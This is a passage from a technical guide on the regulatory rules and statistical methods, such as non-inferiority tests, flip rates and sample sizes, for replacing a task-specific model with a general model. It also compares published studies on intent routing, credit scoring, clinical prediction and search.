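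Annex 11's rules apply to any change of software, though they do not mention language models. They require that quality not fall when a computer system replaces a manual operation. There is no equivalent rule for one model replacing another, but a manufacturer would struggle to defend a lower standard. In the United States, the FDA's rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, also do not mention AI but require companies to validate systems for accuracy, reliability and consistent performance. The software company Scilife reports that in April 2026 the FDA gave inappropriate use of AI its own subsection in a warning letter to a drug manufacturer.

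The EU's proposed Annex 22 would deal with AI directly. Regulators published a draft in July 2025 and took comments until October. It covers models in critical uses, meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models would have to be static, so that they do not learn during use, and deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. They could use them in less critical work if qualified staff check that the output is suitable.

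The draft would therefore rule out a generative replacement for a vial-inspection model. A general image model that always gives the same answer for the same image might still qualify. The manufacturer would then have to measure the performance of the process being replaced and set acceptance criteria at least as high, much like a non-inferiority test that allows no loss of performance. No other rule discussed here makes the old system's performance the minimum so explicitly.

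Many companies objected to the ban. GMP Publishing reports that they wanted regulators to consider the intended use and its risk instead of prohibiting particular technologies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 and is reassessing its position, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The draft still had no final replacement in August (IntuitionLabs, 2026), and in October IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described it as a consultation draft. The ban is therefore not in force, and manufacturers still work under Annex 11.

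The objection has some force, since a ban on generative models would also cover low-risk uses within a critical process. But the regulators' concern about repeatability is reasonable. Like Jev, a general model may answer the same input differently the second time, and a factory would struggle to defend releasing a vial on one reading and rejecting it on the next. American bank regulators also singled out generative AI, but they left it out of their guidance, whereas the European drug regulators proposed banning its use in critical processes.

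### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems that score people's creditworthiness, sort job applications or prioritise emergency calls, as well as medical devices that already need an outside assessment. A model that sorts emergency calls would therefore need an assessment, but the similar model in the running example probably would not, because sorting a bank's customer messages is not listed as high-risk.

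Before a high-risk system goes into use, its *provider* carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that builds a credit scorer for its own use is therefore a provider.

A *substantial modification* triggers a new conformity assessment. Lawmakers defined it as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects compliance with the requirements, or a change to the intended purpose the provider assessed. A bank that replaces its credit model with a general one keeps the same purpose, so it needs a new assessment only if the change was unplanned and affects compliance.

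Replacing the model very probably affects compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act's requirements cover accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and human oversight, and a new model can alter all of these. Its recitals also give a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A bank's best counter-argument would be that it had planned the replacement and included it in the original assessment. The Act explicitly protects planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release, but a single replacement is not continued learning. A bank relying on the general definition of a substantial modification would need to have described the new model and its tests in some detail, much as an American device maker would in a change control plan.

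For the new assessment, the provider updates its risk management records and technical documentation, including signed and dated test reports. It must measure accuracy, but the Act does not require it to compare the new model with the old one. The provider of a credit scorer assesses its own system, whereas a *notified body* (an independent organisation designated by a government) assesses the system in a medical device as part of the device's normal assessment.

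### When the user becomes the provider

An organisation that uses somebody else's high-risk system has fewer duties than the system's provider, but it can become the provider itself. A bank that buys a credit scorer becomes the provider of the resulting system if it replaces the model inside or puts its own name on the product. It also becomes the provider if it uses a general assistant sold for other purposes to score loan applicants. The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system, but it must normally still cooperate and supply information unless it had clearly stated that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one.

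If the bank becomes the provider of a system, it does not also become the provider of the general model the system uses. Providers of general models have separate duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies a general model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing instructions for a model uses no training compute, and fine-tuning one to score loans would normally use far less than a third.

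The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general models have applied since 2 August 2025. As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The later dates apply only if the amendment has become law, so a company should take its deadline from the current consolidated text of Article 113.

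The 2024 text exempts most high-risk systems that were in service before 2 August 2026, but only until their design changes significantly. The recitals equate such a change with a substantial modification. A bank that has run an old credit model for years without any duties under these rules could therefore bring the whole system under them by replacing that model.

### Triggers, evidence and approval

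| Regime | What triggers review | Evidence due | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | New 510(k) with test results and a comparison with a predicate | FDA |
| US device with a change control plan | A change outside the plan's description, methods or performance criteria | Usually a new 510(k); changes inside the plan need only the planned tests, kept on file | FDA outside the plan, the maker inside it |
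| EU drug manufacturing, Annex 11 | Any change to a validated system | Risk assessment, justified retesting and a change record | The manufacturer, subject to inspection |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Substantial modification | New conformity assessment with updated documentation and tests | The provider itself |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | Substantial modification | The same, within the device's own assessment | Notified body |

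## Comparing the two models on the original task

The rules in force do not clearly require a direct comparison, so organisations mostly have to decide for themselves how to show that a new model is as accurate as the old one. The simplest way is to run both models on the same labelled cases, as the bank in the running example did. Its general model routed 1,890 of 2,000 messages correctly, compared with 1,880 for the classifier. Suppose the bank's staff now look at which messages each model got right:

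| | General model right | General model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier right** | 1,820 | 60 |
| **Classifier wrong** | 70 | 50 |

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a *positive flip* is the reverse. The bank has 60 negative flips and 70 positive flips. The other 1,870 messages do not affect the difference in accuracy, because either both models got them right or both got them wrong.

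### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The usual test for a table like this is McNemar's test (1947). As *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) explains, if two models are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other. The bank's 130 flips should then behave like 130 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b is the number of negative flips and c the number of positive flips. For the bank it is 100/130, or about 0.77, which gives a p-value of 0.38. Equally accurate models would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 70 about 38% of the time, so the bank has found no significant difference.

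A test with too few cases will usually find no significant difference even when one model is clearly worse, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the general model is as good as the classifier. Suppose the bank had tested only 100 messages and found seven negative flips and three positive ones. The general model would have scored four points lower, yet the p-value would be 0.34, and a true loss of nine points would still be consistent with the data.

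This mistake is common in published work. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed language model (a copy that needs less memory) was as good as the original. None of the developers had stated in advance how large a loss in performance they would accept.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With enough cases, Kübler and colleagues could detect an accuracy loss of only 0.3%. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did significantly better in one language than in the other by McNemar's test. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, well within the 10 points the researchers had chosen to tolerate.

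### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

The bank needs an estimate of the difference and of how uncertain it is. With b negative flips and c positive flips among n cases:

- difference = (c − b)/n
- standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n)/n

For the bank, the difference is 10/2,000, or 0.5 points in the general model's favour. The standard error is √(130 − 100/2,000)/2,000, or about 0.57 points. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, at −0.44 points, and the upper bound is the same distance above it, at +1.44. Together the two bounds form a 90% confidence interval.

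The conclusions the bank can draw depend on what it set out to show. The *non-inferiority margin*, the largest drop in performance it will accept, is one point here.

| Test | Condition for passing | The bank's result |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority: the new model is better | Lower bound above 0 | Fails, at −0.44 |
| Non-inferiority: the new model is not worse by the margin or more | Lower bound above −1 | Passes, at −0.44 |
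| Equivalence: the models differ by less than the margin in either direction | Both bounds between −1 and +1 | Fails, because the upper bound is +1.44 |

So the general model meets the bank's standard, but the bank has not shown that it is better than the classifier.

Statisticians usually test for equivalence with *two one-sided tests*. One test has to rule out that the new model is worse by the margin or more, and the other that it is better by the margin or more. The bank's comparison fails only the second test, because the general model might be more than one point better, which is no reason to reject it. In simulations from *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, models that were better than the humans passed a non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time but an equivalence test only 3.0% of the time.

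A non-inferiority test therefore suits most substitutions. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends it when the new model has advantages that accuracy does not measure, such as lower cost or simpler implementation. The bank's saving on labelling is one such advantage.

A non-inferiority test with a margin of zero is a superiority test. The draft Annex 22 for drug factories allows no loss of performance, so it would come close to requiring an improvement if inspectors demanded statistical proof.

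The formula above also assumes that both models processed the same messages. If the bank's analysts treated the two scores as coming from separate samples, they would get a standard error of 0.74 points and a lower bound of −0.71. The general model would still pass, but by a smaller margin. The mistake is often more serious. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for typical compressed language models it overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, enough to hide a real decline. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Twenty messages from one customer are not independent, so the bank should either sample one message per customer or use a method for clustered data, such as the one in *Beyond Point Estimates*.

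### Setting the margin from the cost of errors

A margin should be based on what the errors cost. Suppose the bank receives a million messages a year, and the general model would save it $120,000 a year after usage fees. Each misrouted message costs $6 on average, counting staff time and the customer's delay. An extra 20,000 misrouted messages, or a two-point drop in accuracy, would wipe out the saving. If the bank wants to be confident of keeping at least half of the saving, it can accept at most 10,000 extra misrouted messages, so its margin is one percentage point.

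Using one average cost for every error works badly when a few errors cost far more than the rest. If a misrouted fraud report costs $600, it does as much damage as 100 ordinary errors. A general model could then pass the one-point test while losing the bank and its customers a lot of money. The bank can weight each flip by its cost and test the average cost per message instead of accuracy. It will probably also want a separate, stricter margin for fraud reports, and enough fraud reports in the test to check that margin.

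The bank should write the margin down before anyone sees the results. Its general model passes with a margin of 0.5 points and fails with one of 0.4, so a manager who chose the margin afterwards could get either answer. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports similarly close results. It tested compressed models on 542 coding tasks with a margin of three points, or about 16 tasks. At two of the model sizes, the p-value for non-inferiority was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Both would have passed with a slightly wider margin.

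The bank could also lose accuracy gradually. If it replaces its model every year and allows each new one to be a point worse than the last, it could lose five points in five years without failing a test. It can avoid this by keeping the original classifier's answers to a fixed set of messages and comparing every later model with those as well.

### How many cases the test needs

The bank passed with 2,000 messages, but it was somewhat lucky. If the two models were in fact equally accurate, a test of that size would show non-inferiority only about 54% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which they call the *power* of the test. Singh gives a formula for the number of cases required when the models are truly equal:

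n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / margin²

The *flip rate* is the share of cases on which exactly one model is right, here 130 of 2,000, or 6.5%. The number 1.645 corresponds to the one-sided 5% test and 0.842 to 80% power. With a margin of one point, the bank needs about 4,000 messages, twice as many as it has. A margin of half a point would require about 16,000, because the formula squares the margin.

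Singh presents this as a formula for equivalence, but it fits non-inferiority better. An equivalence test has to rule out a meaningful difference in both directions, and with 4,000 messages, two equally accurate models would pass only about 60% of the time. For 80% power, the bank would need nearly 5,600 messages.

The formula does not include task difficulty. Singh estimates that showing a compressed model to be within two points of its original takes 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 749 on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. MMLU requires more questions because compressed models disagree with their originals more often on it. A general model and a trained classifier have much less in common than a model and its compressed copy, so a bank planning a substitution should expect a high flip rate and run a small pilot to measure it.

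To compare the models on 4,000 messages, staff only need to label the ones on which the models disagree. When both models choose the same queue, they are both right or both wrong, so the message adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. In the original 2,000 messages there were between 130 and 180 disagreements, depending on how often the models made the same mistake. The bank could run both models on 4,000 unlabelled messages and label perhaps 260 to 360 of them, ideally without telling the staff which model chose which queue. Kübler and colleagues similarly recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip from public benchmarks. They cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the flips. Labelling only the disagreements doesn't show how accurate either model is, so the bank still needs a smaller random sample with every message labelled.

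### RoBERTa against Claude Haiku

The most useful published comparison for the bank is the one by Rodrigues and Vas, who tested trained classifiers against Claude Haiku 4.5 on two public collections of requests. RoBERTa and Claude Haiku were almost level on CLINC150, but on ATIS, a collection of questions about air travel, the classifier won easily:

| System | ATIS (893 requests) | CLINC150 (5,500 requests) |
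|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 95.9% | 89.1% |
| Word-count classifier, trained on the task | 95.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | 84.1% | 88.5% |

On ATIS, RoBERTa beat Claude Haiku by 11.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.4). Even a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs beat Claude Haiku by 11 points. About 71% of the ATIS test requests are about flights, so always answering "flight" would score about 71%. Rodrigues and Vas attribute part of the gap to the collection's odd compound labels, such as one that combines flight and airfare. Claude Haiku often returned a sensible combination that was not the official one. That partly excuses the errors, but such answers would not help a company whose software expects the official label, and many companies have odd labels of their own.

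Rodrigues and Vas call the CLINC150 result a statistical tie and conclude that the language model "matches" the trained one. The bank should avoid inferring a match from "no significant difference" in this way. Their 95% interval runs from a 0.4-point advantage for Claude Haiku to a 1.7-point advantage for RoBERTa. The corresponding one-sided bound means Claude Haiku could be about 1.5 points worse. Even with 5,500 test requests, it would pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin but fail one with a one-point margin. The interval's width also implies a flip rate of roughly 16%, more than double the bank's. At that rate, a test with a one-point margin would need nearly 10,000 cases.

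The tie also depends on the 1,000 CLINC150 requests that fit no category, because Claude Haiku caught enough of these to make up for its errors on ordinary requests. The published scores imply that it wrongly classified about 158 of the 4,500 ordinary requests as fitting no category, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. At the bank, a general model that behaved like this would send more strange messages to a person, which is probably good, but also some clear fraud reports.

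Rodrigues and Vas also tested noisy speech. They turned 120 requests into synthetic speech, added increasing amounts of noise, and had a speech recogniser transcribe the result. At the loudest setting, where the noise was as loud as the speech, the transcripts had errors in about 29% of their words. Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 98.3% on clean speech to 92.5%, while the word-count classifier's fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. The test did not include RoBERTa, so it does not show that a general model handles noise better than a well-trained classifier.

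The general model's clearest advantage was with new labels, which a trained RoBERTa cannot output at all. RoBERTa scored 96.8% and Claude Haiku 94.3% on the half of the CLINC150 categories that RoBERTa had learned. A company that adds categories every month might well accept a score 2.5 points lower on familiar labels to get a model that works on new ones, but a company whose categories have not changed for years would gain nothing in return.

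The classifier was faster and cheaper. RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds per request, while Claude Haiku typically took 981 milliseconds and exceeded 1,787 milliseconds on one request in twenty. Rodrigues and Vas consider anything over 500 milliseconds too slow for spoken conversation, but nobody would notice a one-second delay in sorting an email. Claude Haiku cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests, or $250 for the bank's million messages a year, which is far less than even a small rise in errors would cost.

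The study covers only one small general model, prompted without examples, and one trained language model of modest size, all in English. Rodrigues and Vas expect that adding examples to the prompt would narrow the gap on ATIS, and a larger general model might also do better. They also found that an earlier result had suggested a large advantage for language models on ATIS only because the rival classifier had been trained on just 56 examples. An organisation that wants a fair comparison should use the classifier it runs, or a retrained version of it, and should write the general model's instructions without looking at the test messages.

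### Credit scoring

Credit data consist of tables, with one row per borrower and columns for income, debts and so on. Several groups now build *tabular foundation models* for such data. Developers usually train them on a wide variety of mostly artificial tables. A bank then gives the model its past loans and their outcomes, and the model uses them to predict outcomes for new cases without further training.

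*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. It used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each method separated borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, had the highest average AUC, at 0.764. CatBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, averaged 0.750, and logistic regression, still a standard method in banking, averaged 0.715. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 sets.

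The researchers also asked whether the difference was large enough to matter, treating any gap smaller than 0.01 as practically equivalent. They estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost, a 43% probability that the two are equivalent, and a probability close to zero that CatBoost is better. This is strong evidence that TabPFN-3 is non-inferior on average across loan sets like these, and weaker evidence that it is superior.

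A bank that already has a validated credit model should probably expect less than the average gain, because TabPFN-3's lead was largest when data were scarce. With 750 loans, its AUC was 0.700 and CatBoost's was 0.677, but with 30,000 loans the AUCs were 0.763 and 0.754. CatBoost won on only one set, which had more than 300,000 loans. TabPFN-3 kept a clear lead when the researchers made defaults very rare, so it may be most attractive for new products and for portfolios with few defaults. It also predicted too few defaults on all 14 sets, a calibration problem that comparing AUCs cannot detect.

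The choice of model matters at least as much as whether it is general or task-specific. The original TabPFN, an early tabular foundation model, scored 0.703, below logistic regression. A result for one foundation model is very weak evidence of how another will perform.

### Clinical prediction

In medicine, prompted language models have mostly done worse than models trained on hospital records. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare an existing model with a possible replacement on the same patients. The existing model used XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, to predict which intensive-care patients with a brain haemorrhage would die in hospital. The possible replacement was GPT-5.3 Instant, a general model accessed through the ChatGPT website in March 2026. Both models received the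 same 18 measurements for each of 435 patients, of whom 86 died.

XGBoost had an AUC of 0.913. GPT-5.3 Instant scored between 0.861 and 0.874, depending on which of four prompt styles the researchers used, and was significantly worse than XGBoost with all four. XGBoost had an advantage because it had learned from other patients at the same three hospitals. But a hospital's existing model usually has that advantage, so the comparison is still a fair guide to what a hospital would lose by switching.

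Comparing the models' accuracy at a single cut-off would have been misleading. When the researchers counted any predicted risk above 50% as a predicted death, XGBoost identified 50 of the 86 deaths and raised false alarms for about 5% of survivors. GPT-5.3 Instant, without examples, identified 83 deaths but raised false alarms for 44% of survivors. Much of this difference comes from the cut-off. The researchers then chose the cut-off that best balanced misses and false alarms for each model, which was 16% for XGBoost and between 74% and 88% for GPT-5.3 Instant. At these cut-offs, XGBoost was right for 83% of patients and GPT-5.3 Instant for 75% to 76%.

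Some odd features of the study may also have affected the general model's results. The researchers submitted all 435 patients in one batch for each prompt, whereas a hospital would assess patients one at a time. When they gave the model examples, all of them patients who had died, its false alarms rose to 62% of survivors. The website did not reveal the model's exact version, so nobody can repeat the test precisely.

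Other studies suggest that the answer varies by task. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) found that untrained language models did far worse than every trained model at predicting death, long stays and readmission, and that asking them to reason step by step made them worse. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reported a better result for an open model that returns probabilities in the same way as Jev. The model predicted deaths in hospital better than XGBoost did (an AUC of 0.926 against 0.902), but it was worse at predicting from emergency triage which patients would be admitted (0.745 against 0.809). Lee and colleagues suggest that trained models do better on operational outcomes like this. That seems plausible, since admission depends partly on local habits and free beds, and a general model has no information about either. Their model was also trained on clinical notes from the database that supplied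 the test patients, so it had more exposure to that source than a model straight from a provider would have.

Tabular foundation models do better than prompted language models on hospital data, as they do on loans. In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, TabPFN and CatBoost were both in the top tier across eight hospital datasets. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability* found that XGBoost was still often the strongest or most stable choice on emergency and intensive-care data, but that tabular foundation models were quickly catching up.

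The ranking can also change from one hospital to another. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* compared TabPFN with XGBoost in several groups of patients. TabPFN scored higher on the internal test patients (0.964 against 0.890) and on later patients (0.925 against 0.846), but XGBoost scored higher on the external group (0.912 against 0.858). The confidence intervals for the external group overlap widely, so the reversal may be due to chance. Even so, a hospital that could run its own comparison would be unwise to rely on someone else's.

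### Grading with an imperfect judge

A message router is easy to grade because each message has one correct queue. A model that writes answers in its own words is harder to grade, and people often use another language model as the judge. The details of grading can matter more than the choice of model. In a small experiment, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and the model's measured accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

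Casey and colleagues faced this problem at Verint when Claude 3 Haiku was approaching retirement. Their product answers questions from company documents and handles about 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven models passed the company's checks on privacy, licensing, bias and cost. They included two newer Claude models, four of Amazon's Nova models, two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Google's Gemma 3. After two OpenAI models failed the format check, the team tested the rest on 200 public questions and 51 internal customer-service questions. (The published refusal rates for the internal set, such as 1.06%, are too fine for 51 questions and would fit 94, so the true number is unclear.)

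The team first checked the automatic judges against three human assessors, who graded a sample of answers together without seeing the automatic grades. A popular off-the-shelf measure of correctness was almost useless on the internal questions, because it accepted about 76% of correct answers and 69% of wrong ones. The team's own judge, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet and read the source documents, did better. It accepted 37 of 40 correct answers and 5 of 14 wrong ones. After allowing for the small sample, Casey and colleagues estimated a *true positive rate* (the share of correct answers it accepts) of 90.5% and a *false positive rate* (the share of wrong answers it accepts) of 37.5%. Because the sample included only 14 wrong answers, the false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%.

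A judge like this makes models look more alike than they are. If one model is 10 points more accurate than another, the measured gap will be only 10 × (0.905 − 0.375) = 10 × 0.53 = 5.3 points. The standard correction is to divide the measured gap by 0.53, which recovers the 10 points.

Casey and colleagues used a Bayesian correction instead. Their program draws a plausible pair of error rates for the judge, uses them to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and then calculates the difference in accuracy between the two models. It repeats this many times, so the interval reflects both the small test set and uncertainty about the judge's error rates. This is better than taking the judge's scores at face value.

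But before it takes the judge's verdict into account, the method treats every answer as equally likely to be right or wrong, which pulls all the estimates towards 50% and makes the gaps between models smaller. With the average error rates, an answer that the judge accepts counts as 71% likely to be correct, and one that it rejects as 13% likely. The true 10-point gap, which is about 5 points in the judge's verdicts, then shrinks to about 3. The method should still usually identify the better model, but it would be risky in a non-inferiority test because it would make a loss look smaller than it is. It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, which may not be true when a Claude model grades other Claude models.

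Some of the results were as follows, with each figure showing the estimated change in correctness from Claude 3 Haiku and its 90% interval:

| Candidate | Internal questions | Public questions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Suitable, but costly and not available in every region |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Chosen as the main model |
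| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Chosen where customers need file processing |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) | Dropped |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | Dropped |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | Dropped |

The team dropped every candidate whose interval included a loss. This rule amounts to a superiority test and is stricter than their written procedure, which only called for removing models with a measurable decrease in correctness. Under a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin, Nova Lite and Gemma 3 would both have passed on these figures. The stricter rule did Verint very little harm, because several other candidates were clearly better than the outgoing model.

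Verint was replacing one general model with another, and its old model was a small one from an earlier generation that newer models could easily beat. A company replacing a trained classifier that is right 94% of the time has much less room for improvement. If the general model were truly half a percentage point more accurate, the bank would need about 16,000 messages for an 80% chance of proving it. Under Verint's rule, the bank would probably have rejected a general model that was slightly more accurate than its classifier and cheaper to maintain.

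## Finding the cases the new model gets wrong and the old one got right

The bank's general model passed the non-inferiority test, but it misrouted 60 messages that the classifier had routed correctly. These negative flips are 3.0% of all 2,000 messages and 3.2% of the 1,880 that the classifier got right.

The two figures are close only because the classifier was nearly always right. Sheng and Lu compared two versions of Qwen on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and found 365 negative flips. That is 12% of all the questions, but 29% of the 1,245 that the older version answered correctly. The higher figure is usually more useful because it estimates the chance that a case the old model gets right will go wrong after the change. Many researchers divide by all cases instead, so anyone comparing published rates has to check the denominator.

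### Which messages the bank would lose

Neither rate shows which messages flipped. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 messages report fraud, and that the classifier sent 95 of them to the fraud team. The general model misroutes 25 of those 95 but catches the five that the classifier missed:

| | Fraud reports | Other messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Classifier right | 95 | 1,785 | 1,880 |
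| Negative flips | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Positive flips | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| General model right | 75 | 1,815 | 1,890 |

*Recall* on fraud (the share of fraud reports that reach the fraud team) falls from 95% with the old model to 75% with the new one, even though overall accuracy rises. Fraud reports are 5% of the messages but 42% of the negative flips (messages the old model got right and the new one gets wrong).

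If a misrouted fraud report costs $600 and any other misrouted message costs $6, the new model's 20 extra fraud errors cost $12,000, while the 30 errors it avoids elsewhere save $180. Over a million messages a year, the bank and its customers would lose about $5.9 million to save $120,000 on labelling.

A drop this large is clear even with 100 fraud reports (p is about 0.0003 on a paired test), but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed. To rule out a loss of two points on fraud, the bank would need about 1,500 fraud reports by Singh's formula, assuming the models differed in correctness on 10% of them. A random sample would need around 30,000 messages to include that many, so the bank should take fraud reports from the fraud team's case files. Those must include reports that went to another team first. Otherwise the classifier would appear to make no mistakes, and the general model could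 not come out ahead.

The new model can also do worse than the old one for a particular group of customers, such as people writing in a second language. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) recommends running both models on the same labelled cases and reporting each group's rates as well as the gap between groups. A gap can shrink because one group's results got worse. For example, if the old classifier were right for 95% of native speakers and 90% of other customers, and the general model were right for 91% and 90%, the gap would fall from five points to one, although neither group's results had improved.

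Small groups also distort the measured gaps between groups. In one of Ceross and Zhu's worked examples, the old model detects 50% of true cases in both groups, while the new one detects 55% in one group and 50% in the other, so the true gap widens by five points. An audit with 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other would on average find an increase of only about three points, because chance differences make the old model look unequal too.

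Checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined cases where a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point. In about 70% of them, results for combinations of race and sex got worse on at least one of two measures. Some of this worsening is probably due to chance, since the combined groups are small. The methods were also fairness adjustments, not model replacements. Still, a bank with enough data should check combinations too.

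### From prediction churn to language models

Engineers studied this problem before large language models became common. In 2016 Milani Fard and colleagues wrote about *prediction churn*, the changes in predictions when developers release a new version of a model. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers as the share of images that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of the same network trained from different random starting points. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of all images with no change in accuracy.

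Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same thing in language tasks. They retrained BERT, a small language model that developers often train as a classifier, with a different random seed. This produced negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of all cases across four tasks. On one of these tasks, recognising duplicate questions, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of all cases, eight times the gain.

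By that standard, the bank's overall rate of 3.0% is unremarkable, since just retraining a classifier could produce it. The bank should worry instead about how many of the flips are fraud reports.

Replacing a task-specific model with a general one will probably cause more negative flips than retraining it would. Xie and colleagues found that changing the architecture or training method often caused more of them than using a larger model or a new seed. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports a similar result for tasks where the output is a structure instead of a single label. Changing the type of model caused more negative flips than updating within the same type, and up to three in ten of the new model's errors were on cases the old model had got right.

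### Replacing keyword search

The closest published parallel to the bank's switch comes from document search. *RAGFlip* replaced BM25, a long-established method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with three neural search models (BGE, E5 and SPLADE). It tested them on two collections of general-knowledge questions and one of financial questions. It counted a search as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top results.

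Every replacement succeeded on more questions than BM25 but failed on some that BM25 had handled. On the Natural Questions collection, with ten results per search, E5 raised the number of successes from 1,600 to 2,959, gaining 1,422 questions and losing 63. When only the top result counted, the replacements lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of BM25's successes, depending on the model and the collection.

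*RAGFlip* also compares replacing a search method with retuning it, which most of this research does not do. Two small adjustments to BM25's settings lost 20 and 23 of the 1,600 successes on Natural Questions, while the three replacements lost between 63 and 97. The difference was proportionally larger on the other two collections. This is good evidence that, at least in search, replacing a method loses more of the earlier successes than retuning it does.

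No replacement was the safest in every test. E5 lost fewer of BM25's successes than BGE did on Natural Questions, but more on the financial questions when searches returned 20 or 50 results. An organisation therefore has to count these losses on its own data.

A flip in one component does not always harm the final result. In one test, a language model answered questions using the passages that each search method found. For 143 questions, BGE missed the relevant passages that BM25 had found. The final answer went from right to wrong for 24 of these (17%), compared with 6% in a control group. For most of the other 119, the language model had already answered wrongly with BM25's passages. The true harm may be smaller, because for some of the 143 questions BGE may have found a good passage that nobody had labelled as relevant.

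### Predicting which cases will flip

It would be useful to know which live messages are likely to flip before anyone has checked the answer. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could predict flips. They studied six updates between open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Five updates were between fairly similar models, and the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was a much bigger change.

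Some of the signals measured a single model's confidence, the gap between its top two options, and how widely it spread its attention over the input. The others compared how differently the two versions distributed probability over the possible answers, the probability each assigned to a given piece of text, and how far their internal representations had moved apart. Sheng and Lu asked whether each signal improved on predictions based only on the new model's confidence.

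No signal worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the most useful signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing the likelihood of the text helped most often on harder mathematics and programming, but not for every update. The programming results are uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 40 negative flips per benchmark. Combining several signals rarely improved on the best single one.

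Even the good results depend on knowing which cases the old model got right, and nobody knows that in advance in a live system. Among questions that the old model had answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the new model's confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

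The signals that compare versions are even harder to use when a general model replaces a task-specific one. Computing them requires probabilities or internal states that providers of closed models usually do not expose. Several also require both models to divide text into the same units, called *tokens*, and the measure of internal change requires representations of the same size. A trained classifier and a general model will rarely meet these conditions. Sheng and Lu did not study replacements from a different model family.

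The bank can still narrow the search by checking where the two models choose different queues. All 60 negative flips are among the 130 to 180 messages on which the models disagreed. The 70 positive flips are also in that group, so a disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right.

### Telling a real flip from random variation

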